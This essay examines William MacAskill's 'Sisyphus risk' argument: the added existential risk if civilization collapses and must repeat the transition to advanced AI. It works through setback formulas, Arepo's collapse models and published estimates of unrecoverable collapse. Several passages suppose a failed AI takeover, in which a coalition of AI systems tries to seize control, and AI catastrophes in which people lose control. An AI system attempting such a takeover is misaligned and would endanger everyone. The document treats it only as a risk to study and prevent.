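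MacAskill calls the extra danger from repeating the transition to advanced AI Sisyphus risk, after the man in Greek myth who had to keep pushing a boulder up a hill. It comes from catastrophic setbacks, which he defines as catastrophes that return civilization to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier. He wrote the draft in about a day, with a lot of help from AI, and published it to get comments. He offers his numbers only as examples.

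### How civilization could collapse after superintelligence

One of MacAskill's examples is a failed AI takeover, which would be the most destructive kind of recoverable AI disaster. A powerful coalition of AI systems tries to seize control. Humans defeat it, perhaps with help from AI systems still on their side, but the struggle causes a nuclear war, cyberattacks on vital services or the loss of nearly the whole electrical grid.

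Other causes are more familiar. Advanced AI might let many people design pathogens long before society had good protection against them. An arms race could greatly enlarge the world's nuclear arsenals before a war broke out.

MacAskill also imagines a slow decline with no single catastrophe. Humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence but has some bad scares, and a popular movement gets advanced AI banned completely. Birth rates keep falling, industries close, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in countries that can no longer make advanced computer chips. In this case the warning shot helps cause the setback. A commenter doubts that birth rates would keep falling, because groups that have many children would gradually replace groups that have few.

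MacAskill thinks it is too optimistic to expect a superintelligence that people can trust to quickly protect the whole world from wars and pandemics. Several rival countries might have superintelligent AI, and they might not let another country's AI override their governments. AI could improve the detection of new diseases, but it could also make bioweapons cheaper.

### Why the timing matters

In most of the cases so far, disaster happened before humanity had developed advanced AI, so the survivors' attempt to develop it replaced one that humanity would have made anyway. If the survivors are sure to recover, only the difference p₂ − p₁ matters. But if humanity has already survived the development of superintelligence, a setback exposes it to the whole risk p₂ when it might otherwise have been safe.

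This table shows how much a setback would change existential risk if p₁ is 10%. It assumes that the survivors always recover, and that without the setback, a world that has survived superintelligence would face no further existential risk.

| Risk in the second attempt (p₂) | Setback before superintelligence | Setback after humanity has survived superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | −2 points | +8 points |
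| 10% | No change | +10 points |
| 15% | +5 points | +15 points |

A disaster before superintelligence can reduce existential risk if people learn enough from it, but after superintelligence, learning can only limit the damage. The main exception is a world where superintelligence has gone badly without killing everyone. For example, if a dictator has used AI to make his rule permanent, a collapse might give people another chance.

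A failed takeover could fall into either category. If people already had a superintelligence they could trust, and it helped them defeat the takeover, the war would destroy a solution they had already found. If they had not yet built one, the main danger would still be ahead of them, and the second attempt at the transition would replace the first.

MacAskill was not completely clear about when the first attempt ends. His draft says it ends with lasting safety, such as stable superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. After a commenter pointed out that a world this safe would hardly be exposed to setbacks, MacAskill agreed that the relevant point comes earlier, when people have solved alignment and can make even superintelligent AI pursue the goals they intend. He added that people might solve alignment gradually, and that a collapse halfway through would still be a very big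 loss.

The 100-year threshold is also rough. If a catastrophe set technology back 100 years but came 150 years after people had solved alignment, they might still know how to align AI. A commenter suggested judging a catastrophe by whether it destroys every aligned superintelligence. By that standard, even a much shorter setback could count.

### The risk from one setback

There are two ways to lose in MacAskill's basic model. The first attempt ends in existential catastrophe with probability p₁. If humanity survives it, which has probability 1 − p₁, there is a chance *q* of a setback. The second attempt then ends in existential catastrophe with probability p₂. The total risk is

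p₁ + (1 − p₁)qp₂.

MacAskill starts from Ord's estimate that existential risk from all causes this century is about one in six, or 17%. He supposes that q is 10% and that the second attempt is as dangerous as the first. The possibility of a setback then adds 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, raising total risk to 18.4%.

The addition would be larger if the second attempt were more dangerous. MacAskill expects it to be, because he thinks today's society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar, and a new civilization would probably be closer to average. If p₁ is 5%, p₂ is 20% and q is 10%, the setback adds 1.9 points, almost two fifths of the risk in the first attempt.

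In a reply to a commenter, MacAskill writes that he is unsure whether a catastrophe that humanity survives makes a later existential catastrophe more or less likely. He doesn't put much weight on the idea that later generations would remember the disaster and take more care, because he doubts that the 1918 influenza made people better prepared for Covid-19. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that researchers developed Covid-19 vaccines very quickly and might not have done so without experience of earlier pandemics.

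q matters as much as p₂, and MacAskill gives little evidence for setting it at 10%. If q were 1%, the addition in his second example would be only 0.19 percentage points.

Even so, the model could change which dangers seem most important. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after superintelligence, and the second attempt carries a 10% risk, MacAskill calculates that the war's indirect effect adds 0.5 percentage points. He leaves out the chance that humanity doesn't survive the first attempt. If that chance is 17%, the indirect effect adds about 0.4 points, still four times the direct risk.

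The model would probably add less to the importance of climate change. One commenter thinks superintelligence would almost certainly solve climate change, so a collapse caused by the climate would have to come before superintelligence. In that case, the second attempt at the transition would only replace the first.

The basic model also assumes that the survivors always recover. If they fail to recover with probability *u*, the addition becomes

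(1 − p₁)q[u + (1 − u)p₂].

With MacAskill's first set of numbers and a u of 5%, this is about 1.8 points instead of 1.4.

### Repeated setbacks

A second civilization could survive superintelligence and then collapse too. To allow for any number of collapses, MacAskill assumes that every attempt has the same risk of existential catastrophe, *p*, and the same chance of a setback if humanity survives it, *q*. Let *E* be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. After each setback it is back where it started and faces E again, so

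E = p + (1 − p)qE.

Moving the terms with E to one side gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

The average number of attempts is 1 / (1 − (1 − p)q). If p is 17%, the results are:

| Chance of a setback after each success (q) | Total risk with at most one setback | Total risk with any number of setbacks | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% | 1.7 |
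| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 4.0 |

Repetition hardly matters when q is 10%, because a third attempt is very unlikely. When q is 90%, humanity will probably keep trying until an attempt fails. As q approaches 100%, eventual catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if each attempt is fairly safe.

MacAskill uses the formula to ask whether it is better to make the first attempt safer or to prevent setbacks. A small cut in p is worth

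(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))

times as much as an equal cut in q. If p is 17% and q is 10%, reducing p by one percentage point does about 6.4 times as much good. Humanity faces p in every attempt, whereas q matters only by creating extra attempts.

Reducing q becomes as valuable as an equal reduction in p only when q reaches 1 − p(1 − p), which is 91% if p is 10% and 75% if p is 50%. Few people would think setbacks are that likely. But reducing q can be worth doing even when it is less valuable. If p is 10% and q is at least 10%, a cut in q is at least a tenth as valuable as an equal cut in p, so preventing setbacks would be the better use of effort if it were more than ten times as easy.

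A commenter thinks it may be more natural to compare proportional cuts. Doubling the money for alignment research might remove a tenth of p, whatever p was. On this comparison, work on setbacks becomes as valuable as work on making the first attempt safe when q reaches 1 / (2 − p), or about 55% if p is 17%. With q at 10%, though, cutting p by a given proportion is about 11 times as valuable as cutting q by the same proportion. MacAskill's own numbers therefore favor making the first attempt safe, at least until someone has made it safe or finds a very cheap way to prevent setbacks.

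### Chance or ignorance?

The most important objection is that surviving once may be good evidence that humanity would survive again. A commenter compares a fair coin with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After landing heads once, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, while the other coin will always land heads.

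The difficulty of aligning AI might be like the second coin. Perhaps a method such as training on enough data always works, or perhaps no method can work. In either case, if humanity survived the first attempt, the second would carry no risk from AI that pursues its own goals, as long as people could find the method again.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of AI existential risk, also distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Grossi presents the commentary as a reminder of the philosophical limitations of "linear" models of risk. MacAskill's formula has a limitation of this kind if people use the same number for p₁ and p₂ without asking where it came from.

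Most people's uncertainty is probably a mixture. Suppose someone thinks the true risk per attempt is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. The risk in the first attempt is 10%. Humanity would survive in all of the safe worlds and in 80% of the dangerous ones, so if it survives the first attempt, the chance that it is in a dangerous world falls from 50% to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The risk in the second attempt is 20% of that, or about 8.9%.

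The size of the fall depends on how far apart the possibilities are. If σ² is the variance of the possible risks, the risk after surviving once is

p − σ² / (1 − p).

All of the following beliefs imply a 10% risk in the first attempt:

| Belief about the true risk per attempt | Risk in the second attempt |
|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 10% |
| Equally likely to be 0% or 20% | 8.9% |
| 80% likely to be 0%, 20% likely to be 50% | 5.6% |
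| 90% likely to be 0%, 10% likely to be 100% | 0% |

The objection therefore removes Sisyphus risk only for people who think alignment is either certain to succeed or certain to fail. It makes little difference for someone who expects a moderate risk either way.

The calculation also assumes that both attempts are equally difficult. Humanity might survive the first attempt because alignment is easy, in which case it should be easy again. But if humanity survives because the people in charge are careful, we could infer little about their successors several centuries later. That would even support MacAskill's argument that a new civilization would probably do worse.

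MacAskill accepts that the objection should lower the estimated risk from alignment in a second attempt. But he replies that it also affects the value of alignment work today, which doesn't achieve much either in worlds where AI takeover is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Another commenter thinks he dismisses the worlds where takeover is nearly impossible too quickly, because other catastrophes are then the main threat to the future and preventing them is more important.

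MacAskill also suggests that avoiding engineered pandemics depends more on chance than aligning AI does. Surviving decades of dangerous biotechnology would not prove that nobody would ever release a pathogen. A second civilization would face that danger again, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

### Would anyone still know how to align AI?

If survivors inherited a good understanding of alignment, p₂ could be much lower than p₁. But MacAskill thinks they would probably lose nearly all of that knowledge unless people make a special effort to preserve it.

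Most alignment research exists only as digital files. An ordinary solid-state drive may start losing data after a few years without power, because it stores data as electric charge, which leaks away. Hard drives last longer, but their moving parts wear out. Data centers need cooling, fire protection and regular maintenance. Some newer storage media, such as quartz glass, might last much longer, but survivors would need advanced equipment to read them.

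Even a perfectly preserved AI model would be useless without a computer to run it. Chips and other parts degrade with age, the model needs many compatible pieces of software, and some systems won't start without contacting their maker's servers. MacAskill expects that by the time survivors could operate a data center, the old hardware would no longer work.

Files also leave out what researchers know from experience. MacAskill points out that alignment, unlike farming, is a skill only a small community has. A collapse that killed 90% to 99% of people would probably kill most of these researchers, and the rest would be busy finding food.

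Several commenters are more hopeful because no single drive has to last if people keep copying the files to new ones. Copying a few gigabytes of papers costs almost nothing, so the knowledge would disappear only if nobody anywhere could make a working computer or drive before the last copy failed. That loss is quite plausible if the setback returns the world to 1920s technology, but less so if a few countries keep some electronics industry.

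Whether stored information survives depends on how long recovery takes. One commenter expects specially made hard drives to survive because he assumes recovery would take less than a century. But a 100-year setback in technology could take much longer than 100 years to reverse, and Rodriguez's best guess for regaining industry after the loss of farming ranged up to 3,700 years. Printed books might last that long, though no hard drive would.

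Survivors would also have strong reasons to look for old knowledge. Investors could make a fortune by learning which technologies had succeeded, and historians would be fascinated by a civilization more advanced than their own. By the time people were close to building advanced AI again, they might have the technology to read damaged drives. They would know that an earlier civilization had built something like superintelligence, and could start regulating it much sooner than we did.

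But the same knowledge could make the second attempt more hurried. We spent decades unsure whether advanced AI was possible. People who knew it was, and roughly how to build it, might invest in it as soon as they had computers. The commenter who describes these benefits also worries about this, because AI progress is already frighteningly fast.

Even if the knowledge were completely lost, people might rediscover it along with the closely related methods that make AI capable. This would be another reason to expect a second success if the first came from technical work rather than luck.

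Suppose the second attempt carries a 2% risk if alignment knowledge survives and a 20% risk if it doesn't. If these two outcomes are equally likely, p₂ is 11%. With p₁ at 5% and q at 10%, Sisyphus risk is about 1 percentage point, compared with 1.9 if the knowledge were certain to be lost.

MacAskill therefore wants people to print the most important findings on acid-free paper or microfilm. Both can last for centuries, and survivors could read them with simple tools. People could store copies in several places, along with general scientific knowledge. When a commenter asked whether archiving AI safety papers was a dumb idea, MacAskill replied that it could be very cheap for the good it might do. Another commenter had started a downloadable archive but hadn't updated it for a couple of years. Such an archive would be most useful if it covered controlling AI in more detail than building it.

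### Could surviving AI prevent the setback?

Some commenters think that a world with advanced AI would be much harder to set back. Robots don't catch diseases or need farms. If they could already do most physical work, they could keep mines and power stations running through a pandemic that killed most people, and a few AI systems could hold expert knowledge of almost every subject. One commenter argues that a pandemic could therefore cause such a setback only if it struck before robots reached human ability, which makes a q of 10% look too high.

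One commenter suggests that survivors could also use the AI to help preserve it. They might still have working chips for the first couple of decades, and a superintelligence could advise them on how to copy it to more durable storage and make simple replacement parts. The commenter thinks they would very likely succeed.

These arguments are strong for pandemics, because a disease would leave the machines undamaged. They are much weaker for a failed AI takeover, which is when AI is least likely to prevent a setback. An attack on the electrical grid would disable robots and data centers, and people who had just fought a war against AI might destroy the systems that remained, including some that had helped them. Even if they wanted to keep the loyal systems, they might not be able to identify them.

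Settlements in space could also offer protection, since a war or disease on Earth might not reach them, but they could take a long time to become independent. MacAskill estimates that civilization could double its energy use about 40 times, to roughly a trillion times today's level, before it had to expand beyond the solar system. He thinks this could take decades, depending on how fast industry grew, and a single catastrophe during that time might still destroy everything.

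### Arepo's models of many collapses

Before MacAskill's draft, Arepo had built three models of a civilization that may collapse many times. They are Markov chains, in which a system moves between a fixed set of states with a given probability for each move. The states include extinction, preindustrial society, industrial society and a "time of perils", the period after people become able to destroy their civilization and before they are safe from doing so. Success means settling other star systems, which Arepo treats as roughly equivalent to lasting safety.

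Arepo mainly argues that regaining today's technology after a collapse isn't enough, because survivors would still have to get through the time of perils. MacAskill agrees but focuses on what happens after superintelligence, while Arepo's models also cover earlier collapses and treat AI as one danger among several.

In the **cyclical model**, every civilization at a given level of technology has the same chances, no matter how many have failed before it. The model is close to MacAskill's formula for repeated setbacks.

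In the **decay model**, a civilization's chances depend on how many collapses came before it. The first new civilization might have some coal, and later ones almost none. Arepo allows that survivors might at first be more careful with dangerous technology and could even have better chances than we do, but he expects the loss of resources to outweigh this eventually.

The perils-focused model divides the time of perils into years of progress, so it can include depressions and other small setbacks that prolong the danger. It also tracks the number of self-sustaining settlements on other planets, because having more of them is safer.

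Arepo later turned these ideas into calculators, and *two tools for rethinking existential risk* gives an early estimate as an example. He put the chance of eventual success at 52% from today, 28% for a later civilization that had recovered to a new time of perils, and 23% from a preindustrial state. On these numbers, a collapse to preindustrial technology would be 56% as bad as extinction, and most of the loss would remain even after a full recovery. He warns readers not to take the estimate too seriously, and other people who tried the calculator got very different answers.

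A simpler version of the decay model appears in Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*. If a civilization has a yearly chance *r* of collapsing and needs *N* years to get through the time of perils, its chance of succeeding without a collapse is

(1 − r)^N.

Each civilization uses up the most accessible resources, so Arepo assumes that the next one needs more time. He calls the multiplier "friction". With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the formula gives these chances of success:

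| Civilization | If the time of perils normally lasts 120 years | If it normally lasts 360 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ours, which has already survived about 80 years | 96% | 76% |
| The next one, if it needs the same total time | 89% | 70% |
| The next one, if it needs 1.4 times as long | 84% | 60% |
| The next one, if it needs 4 times as long | 62% | 24% |
| The next one, if it needs 16 times as long | 15% | 0.3% |

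The second row, calculated from Arepo's formula, shows a harm unrelated to resources. We have already survived about 80 years with nuclear weapons, and a new civilization would have to survive a similar period. A collapse before superintelligence would therefore do some harm even if the second civilization were as capable and careful as ours. To compare the two attempts fairly, p₁ should include only the dangers still ahead of us, while p₂ should include the whole time of perils.

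The lower rows depend on friction, which Arepo says is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that survivors might find the task as easy as we did, or easier, because they could salvage so much from our cities. Arepo thinks the benefit would be small and temporary because he expects much of the metal we have refined to corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. But he says little about the knowledge survivors would inherit. If old textbooks let them get through the 120-year period in 60 years, their chance of success under the formula would be 94%.

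Worsening odds matter more when collapses are common. In MacAskill's repeated model, the first attempt could have a risk of 17% and every later attempt a risk of 30%, instead of 17% each time. If q is 10%, this change raises total risk only from 18.5% to 19.7%, because most civilizations that survive the first attempt never need another. If q is 50%, total risk rises from 29% to 36%.

If each collapse makes success much less likely, humanity may run out of good chances long before it runs out of time. Arepo concludes that saving resources for several later civilizations could then be more useful than helping the next one recover quickly. In that case, a nuclear war would also be worse than a pandemic that killed the same number of people, because the war would destroy materials that survivors could have reused.

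The formula suits risks that accumulate each year, such as nuclear war, better than it suits AI. A civilization that developed superintelligence twice as fast would spend half as long exposed to that risk, but it might also have half as long to learn to control the AI. Arepo accepts that his argument is irrelevant if advanced AI arrives within little more than a decade, causes extinction if it goes wrong and solves all our other problems if it goes well. A failed takeover that wrecks civilization but leaves survivors would contradict the assumption that AI must either kill everyone or make the world safe.

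## Published probabilities of unrecoverable collapse

Few researchers have estimated the chance that humanity would never recover from a collapse. Cited figures range from well under 5% to more than 40%, but much of this gap comes from measuring different things. Some figures concern extinction, others the return of modern technology, and others all the long-run value that a disaster might destroy.

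### MacAskill and Ord

In December 2025, MacAskill restated his estimate that if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million survivors, the chance of eventually regaining today's technology would be well over 95%. This puts *u* below 5%. The estimate is a personal judgement and has no time limit, so a recovery that took 10,000 years would count. It also covers only the return of technology, so it is compatible with worrying about a second transition to advanced AI.

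Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He intends these numbers to show the right order of magnitude. Some critics think his figures for pandemics and climate change are too high.

Ord's table gives one probability for each danger, which covers extinction, unrecoverable collapse and dystopia combined. It does not give separate probabilities for these outcomes.

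The table at least sets an upper limit. If the existential risk from nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, the chance that such a war happens this century and causes an unrecoverable collapse can't be higher than that. A 1 in 1,000 risk could combine a 10% chance of a war that ruins civilization with a 1% chance of never recovering from it, but many other combinations give the same figure. Ord's figure therefore can't be compared directly with MacAskill's, which assumes the catastrophe has already happened.

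### Losing food or industry

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) used a survey about how much of humanity's long-term potential various disasters would destroy. David Denkenberger works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. ALLFED had sent the survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. A quarter of them, or about eight, replied, including two who co-wrote the paper.

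The survey's average answer for a full-scale nuclear war was a 42% loss, and responses ranged from about 1% to 90%. Co-author Anders Sandberg separately estimated 7%. For a 10% shortfall in the world's food, the survey average was 13% and Sandberg's estimate was 0.03%.

These figures include long-run harms other than unrecoverable collapse. In *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger (2018) explains that he had widened his model to include worse values ending up in advanced AI and a greater chance of later catastrophes, such as totalitarianism. Someone certain that civilization would recover could still have answered 42%. The figures are therefore poor estimates of *u*, but they come closer than most to measuring the total long-run harm of a disaster.

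Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, studied a disaster more like an AI attack. A coordinated cyberattack could shut down electricity and industry worldwide, or people might cut the power themselves to stop a rogue AI. Audience members at a 2018 effective altruism conference estimated the loss of long-term potential at 16% on average, while Sandberg again estimated 7%.

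The 16% average depends heavily on how Denkenberger and his colleagues coded the answers. Respondents chose from four ranges, and half chose the highest, 10% to 100%. The study recorded those answers as 30%, so they account for 15 of the 16 percentage points. The average would have been about 6% if the study had recorded them as 10%, and about 51% if it had recorded them as 100%. The respondents had also just watched a presentation on the subject.

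Sandberg estimated a 0.4% probability of unrecoverable collapse if the world lost a tenth of its industry. The other model uses 13%, a figure taken from the food survey because the two kinds of disaster could overlap.

The answers can be checked by working out what they imply over a century. The 2022 study's main model gives an average chance of about 0.6% a year of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, or 45% over a century. If such a war destroyed 42% of humanity's potential, the expected loss would be about 19%. Sandberg's figures of 0.5% a year and 7% per war give about 2.8%. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%. He may think war is less likely, and his figure probably leaves out most indirect effects, but a gap this large is hard to explain by differences in definition alone.

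The survey's estimate for food is even harder to believe. In the main model, a 10% shortfall occurs in about 3% of years. If each one destroyed 13% of humanity's remaining potential, about a third of it would be lost within a century, nearly twice Ord's total for all dangers combined. Sandberg's figures imply a loss of about 0.03%, more than a thousand times smaller.

Denkenberger and his colleagues tried to compare preparation for these disasters with AI safety research, and ALLFED would benefit if donors chose preparation. Two of the four authors had also published on AI safety. Including Sandberg's lower estimates was a good way to show how much the answers depend on who gives them.

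### AI catastrophe and AI extinction

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Rose Hadshar reports their forecasts about AI in a post written with the institute. In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

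*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The last column below divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe:

| Danger and forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
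| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes, experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| All causes, superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Some forecasters argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Others replied that an AI could use many different weapons and might need to succeed only once. The superforecasters' ratio for AI is nearly ten times their ratio for nuclear weapons, which supports Beckstead's treating AI as an exception.

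The 25% mainly describes how often an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, while *u* concerns what happens when it doesn't. The 25% is therefore not the chance that a survivable AI disaster later leads to extinction. Suppose 1,000 possible futures match the experts' forecasts. AI causes a catastrophe in 120 of them and extinction in 30 of those, so humanity survives the catastrophe in the other 90. The ratio is 25% whether the survivors recover in all 90 or never rebuild industry in any of them, because life without industry is not extinction.

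The survivors could also die out after 2100, which the forecasts would miss. In a later survey, superforecasters gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and a 3% chance by 2200 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labor, arrived by 2070. The survey didn't ask how much of this increase would come from survivors of an earlier disaster dying out.

Dividing one median by another also does not give a typical forecaster's ratio. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 12% and 40%, and the chance of extinction at 8%, 1% and 3%. The medians are 12% and 3%, which again give a ratio of 25%. But the individual ratios are 80%, 8.3% and 7.5%, so their median is 8.3%.

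Nobody yet knows how accurate the forecasts are. For dates after 2030, the tournament rewarded people for correctly predicting what other forecasters would say, and those who did this best also gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of experts (only five people), the median chance was 3% for an AI catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, a ratio of 8%. They may have been better forecasters in general, or just better at guessing their colleagues' opinions.

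The tournament was meant to help participants learn from one another, but *The extinction tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that discussion did not bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it examine their disagreement. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also considers harms such as very low well-being, but groups them with extinction, so it too gives no separate estimate for collapse.

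The tournament's forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost four years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Today's forecasters might give very different answers.

### The 22% and 23% estimates

A 2023 LessWrong analysis, entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, directly estimated how many AI catastrophes would be recoverable. It distinguished catastrophes in which people lose control of AI from those in which they keep control but use it disastrously, for example to engineer a pandemic. It gave a 22% chance of existential catastrophe for the first kind and 23% for the second.

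The analysis began with a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, a figure that combined predictions from the forecasting website Metaculus with an estimate of when AGI will arrive. The analysis then sorted possible catastrophes by whether competition was intense or mild, whether AI advanced quickly or slowly, whether one system or several became dominant, and whether AI shared human goals.

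These four distinctions produce 16 scenarios. For example, the analysis gave a 60% chance of intense competition, then a 50% chance of rapid progress, a 60% chance of one dominant system and a 70% chance of bad goals. Multiplying these gives that scenario 12.6% of all AI catastrophes. The writers next judged how often each scenario would involve a loss of control, and how often people could recover. Adding up the scenarios gave these shares:

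| Kind of AI catastrophe | Existential | Recoverable | Total | Chance of being existential, given its kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | 22% | 13% | 35% | 63% |
| People keep control of AI | 23% | 42% | 65% | 35% |
| Both | 45% | 55% | 100% | 45% |

The analysis labels 22% and 23% as conditional probabilities, but they are shares of all AI catastrophes. Only 35% of the catastrophes involve a loss of control, so the chance that one of those is existential is 22/35, or 63%. For catastrophes without a loss of control, the chance is 23/65, or 35%. Multiplying the original shares by 26% gives the final estimates of 5.7% and 6.0%, which add up to an 11.7% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070.

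Even the corrected figures deserve little weight. The writers' own judgements about recoverability largely determine the result, and multiplying them through 16 scenarios doesn't make them more reliable. They argue that an engineered pandemic that killed 95% of people would be enough to collapse civilization, because survivors would lack fuel they could extract without heavy machinery. But some large coal deposits are close to the surface, and MacAskill is far more optimistic even if 99.9% die. When a commenter criticized the treatment of pandemics, one of the writers admitted that they should have spoken to at least a few researchers instead of relying so much on the literature.

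The analysis also does not cover what happens after a recoverable catastrophe. It estimates how common such disasters would be, but not whether they would make the next attempt at advanced AI more dangerous.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Condition | Outcome | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill (2025) | 99.9% of people die | Today's technology returns | Well over 95% | Personal judgement |
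| Rodriguez (2020) | Civilization collapses after 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people die | Extinction within about a generation | Below 0.01%, 1–10% or 10–30% | Judgement based on a review of evidence |
| Rodriguez (draft, 2019–20) | Survivors lose industry and farming | Industry returns before a natural extinction | 97–99.99% | Simple model |
| Ord (2020) | None; next 100 years | Any existential catastrophe | 1 in 6; 1 in 10 from AI | Personal judgement |
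| Denkenberger and colleagues (2022) | Full-scale nuclear war | Loss of long-term potential | 42%; Sandberg 7% | Survey; one author's judgement |
| The same study | 10% food shortfall | Loss of long-term potential | 13%; Sandberg 0.03% | Survey; one author's judgement |
| Denkenberger and colleagues (2021) | Global loss of industry | Loss of long-term potential | 16%; Sandberg 7% | Audience poll; one author's judgement |
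| The same study | Loss of 10% of industry | Loss of long-term potential | 13%; Sandberg 0.4% | Borrowed from food survey; one author's judgement |
| Tournament experts (2022), from Hadshar | None; by 2100 | AI catastrophe; AI extinction | 12%; 3% | Median forecast |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022), from Hadshar | None; by 2100 | AI catastrophe; AI extinction | 2.13%; 0.38% | Median forecast |
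| LessWrong analysis (2023) | An AI catastrophe happens | It is existential | 45% | Scenarios and judgement |
| Arepo | Collapse to preindustrial technology | Humanity eventually settles other star systems | 23% | Calculator with the user's own estimates |

The death toll explains some of the differences between the estimates. Rodriguez's estimates rise steeply as the number of survivors falls from 4 billion to 800,000. But the death toll can't explain why a nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential by 42% according to one survey, while MacAskill puts the chance of permanent technological loss below 5% after a disaster that leaves far fewer survivors. The survey's figure covers much more than the loss of technology.

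Regaining technology is also much easier than reaching lasting safety. Arepo's early estimates imply that a preindustrial civilization would have about an 82% chance of reaching a new time of perils, but only a 28% chance of success from there. Most failures in his example therefore happen after recovery, and they would remain even if MacAskill is right to be optimistic about regaining technology.

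The estimates in the table are less independent than they seem. The Forethought Foundation funded Rodriguez's study of extinction, and she thanks MacAskill for his guidance. MacAskill relies on her work when he discusses which skills would survive a collapse. Sandberg supplied the alternative estimates in both of Denkenberger's studies, and the LessWrong analysis used Rodriguez's earlier work on nuclear war. Tournament participants saw previous expert estimates before making their own. If these researchers share a mistake, such as too much confidence in how quickly survivors could learn to farm, comparing their estimates would not reveal it.

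### The missing estimate

None of these figures measures how much a recoverable AI disaster would change existential risk. In the terms used earlier, that change is *u* + (1 − *u*)p₂ − p₁. Rodriguez and MacAskill give some guidance on *u*, and Ord's 10% can serve as a rough value for p₁. The change depends mostly on p₂, and there is no good published estimate of p₂ after an AI disaster.

The poll on the loss of industry comes closest to filling the gap. Suppose p₁ is 10% and losing industry reduces humanity's potential only by raising existential risk. The poll's 16% loss would then lower the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 75.6%, while Sandberg's 7% would lower it to 83.7%. If *u* is 5%, p₂ would be about 20% using the poll's figure and 12% using Sandberg's.

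These figures are only a rough translation, because respondents were also supposed to consider worse values and were not asked specifically about AI. The lowest available answer was a loss of less than 0.1%, so they had no clear way to say that a disaster might improve humanity's prospects by making people more careful. The poll therefore can't settle whether the overall effect is harmful.

A new forecasting tournament could ask about p₂ directly, but its wording would have to address Greaves's problem of separating what a disaster causes from what it reveals. The superforecasters who answered the later survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but when told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of human extinction. Organizers could limit a similar increase by telling forecasters in advance how hard the AI is to control.
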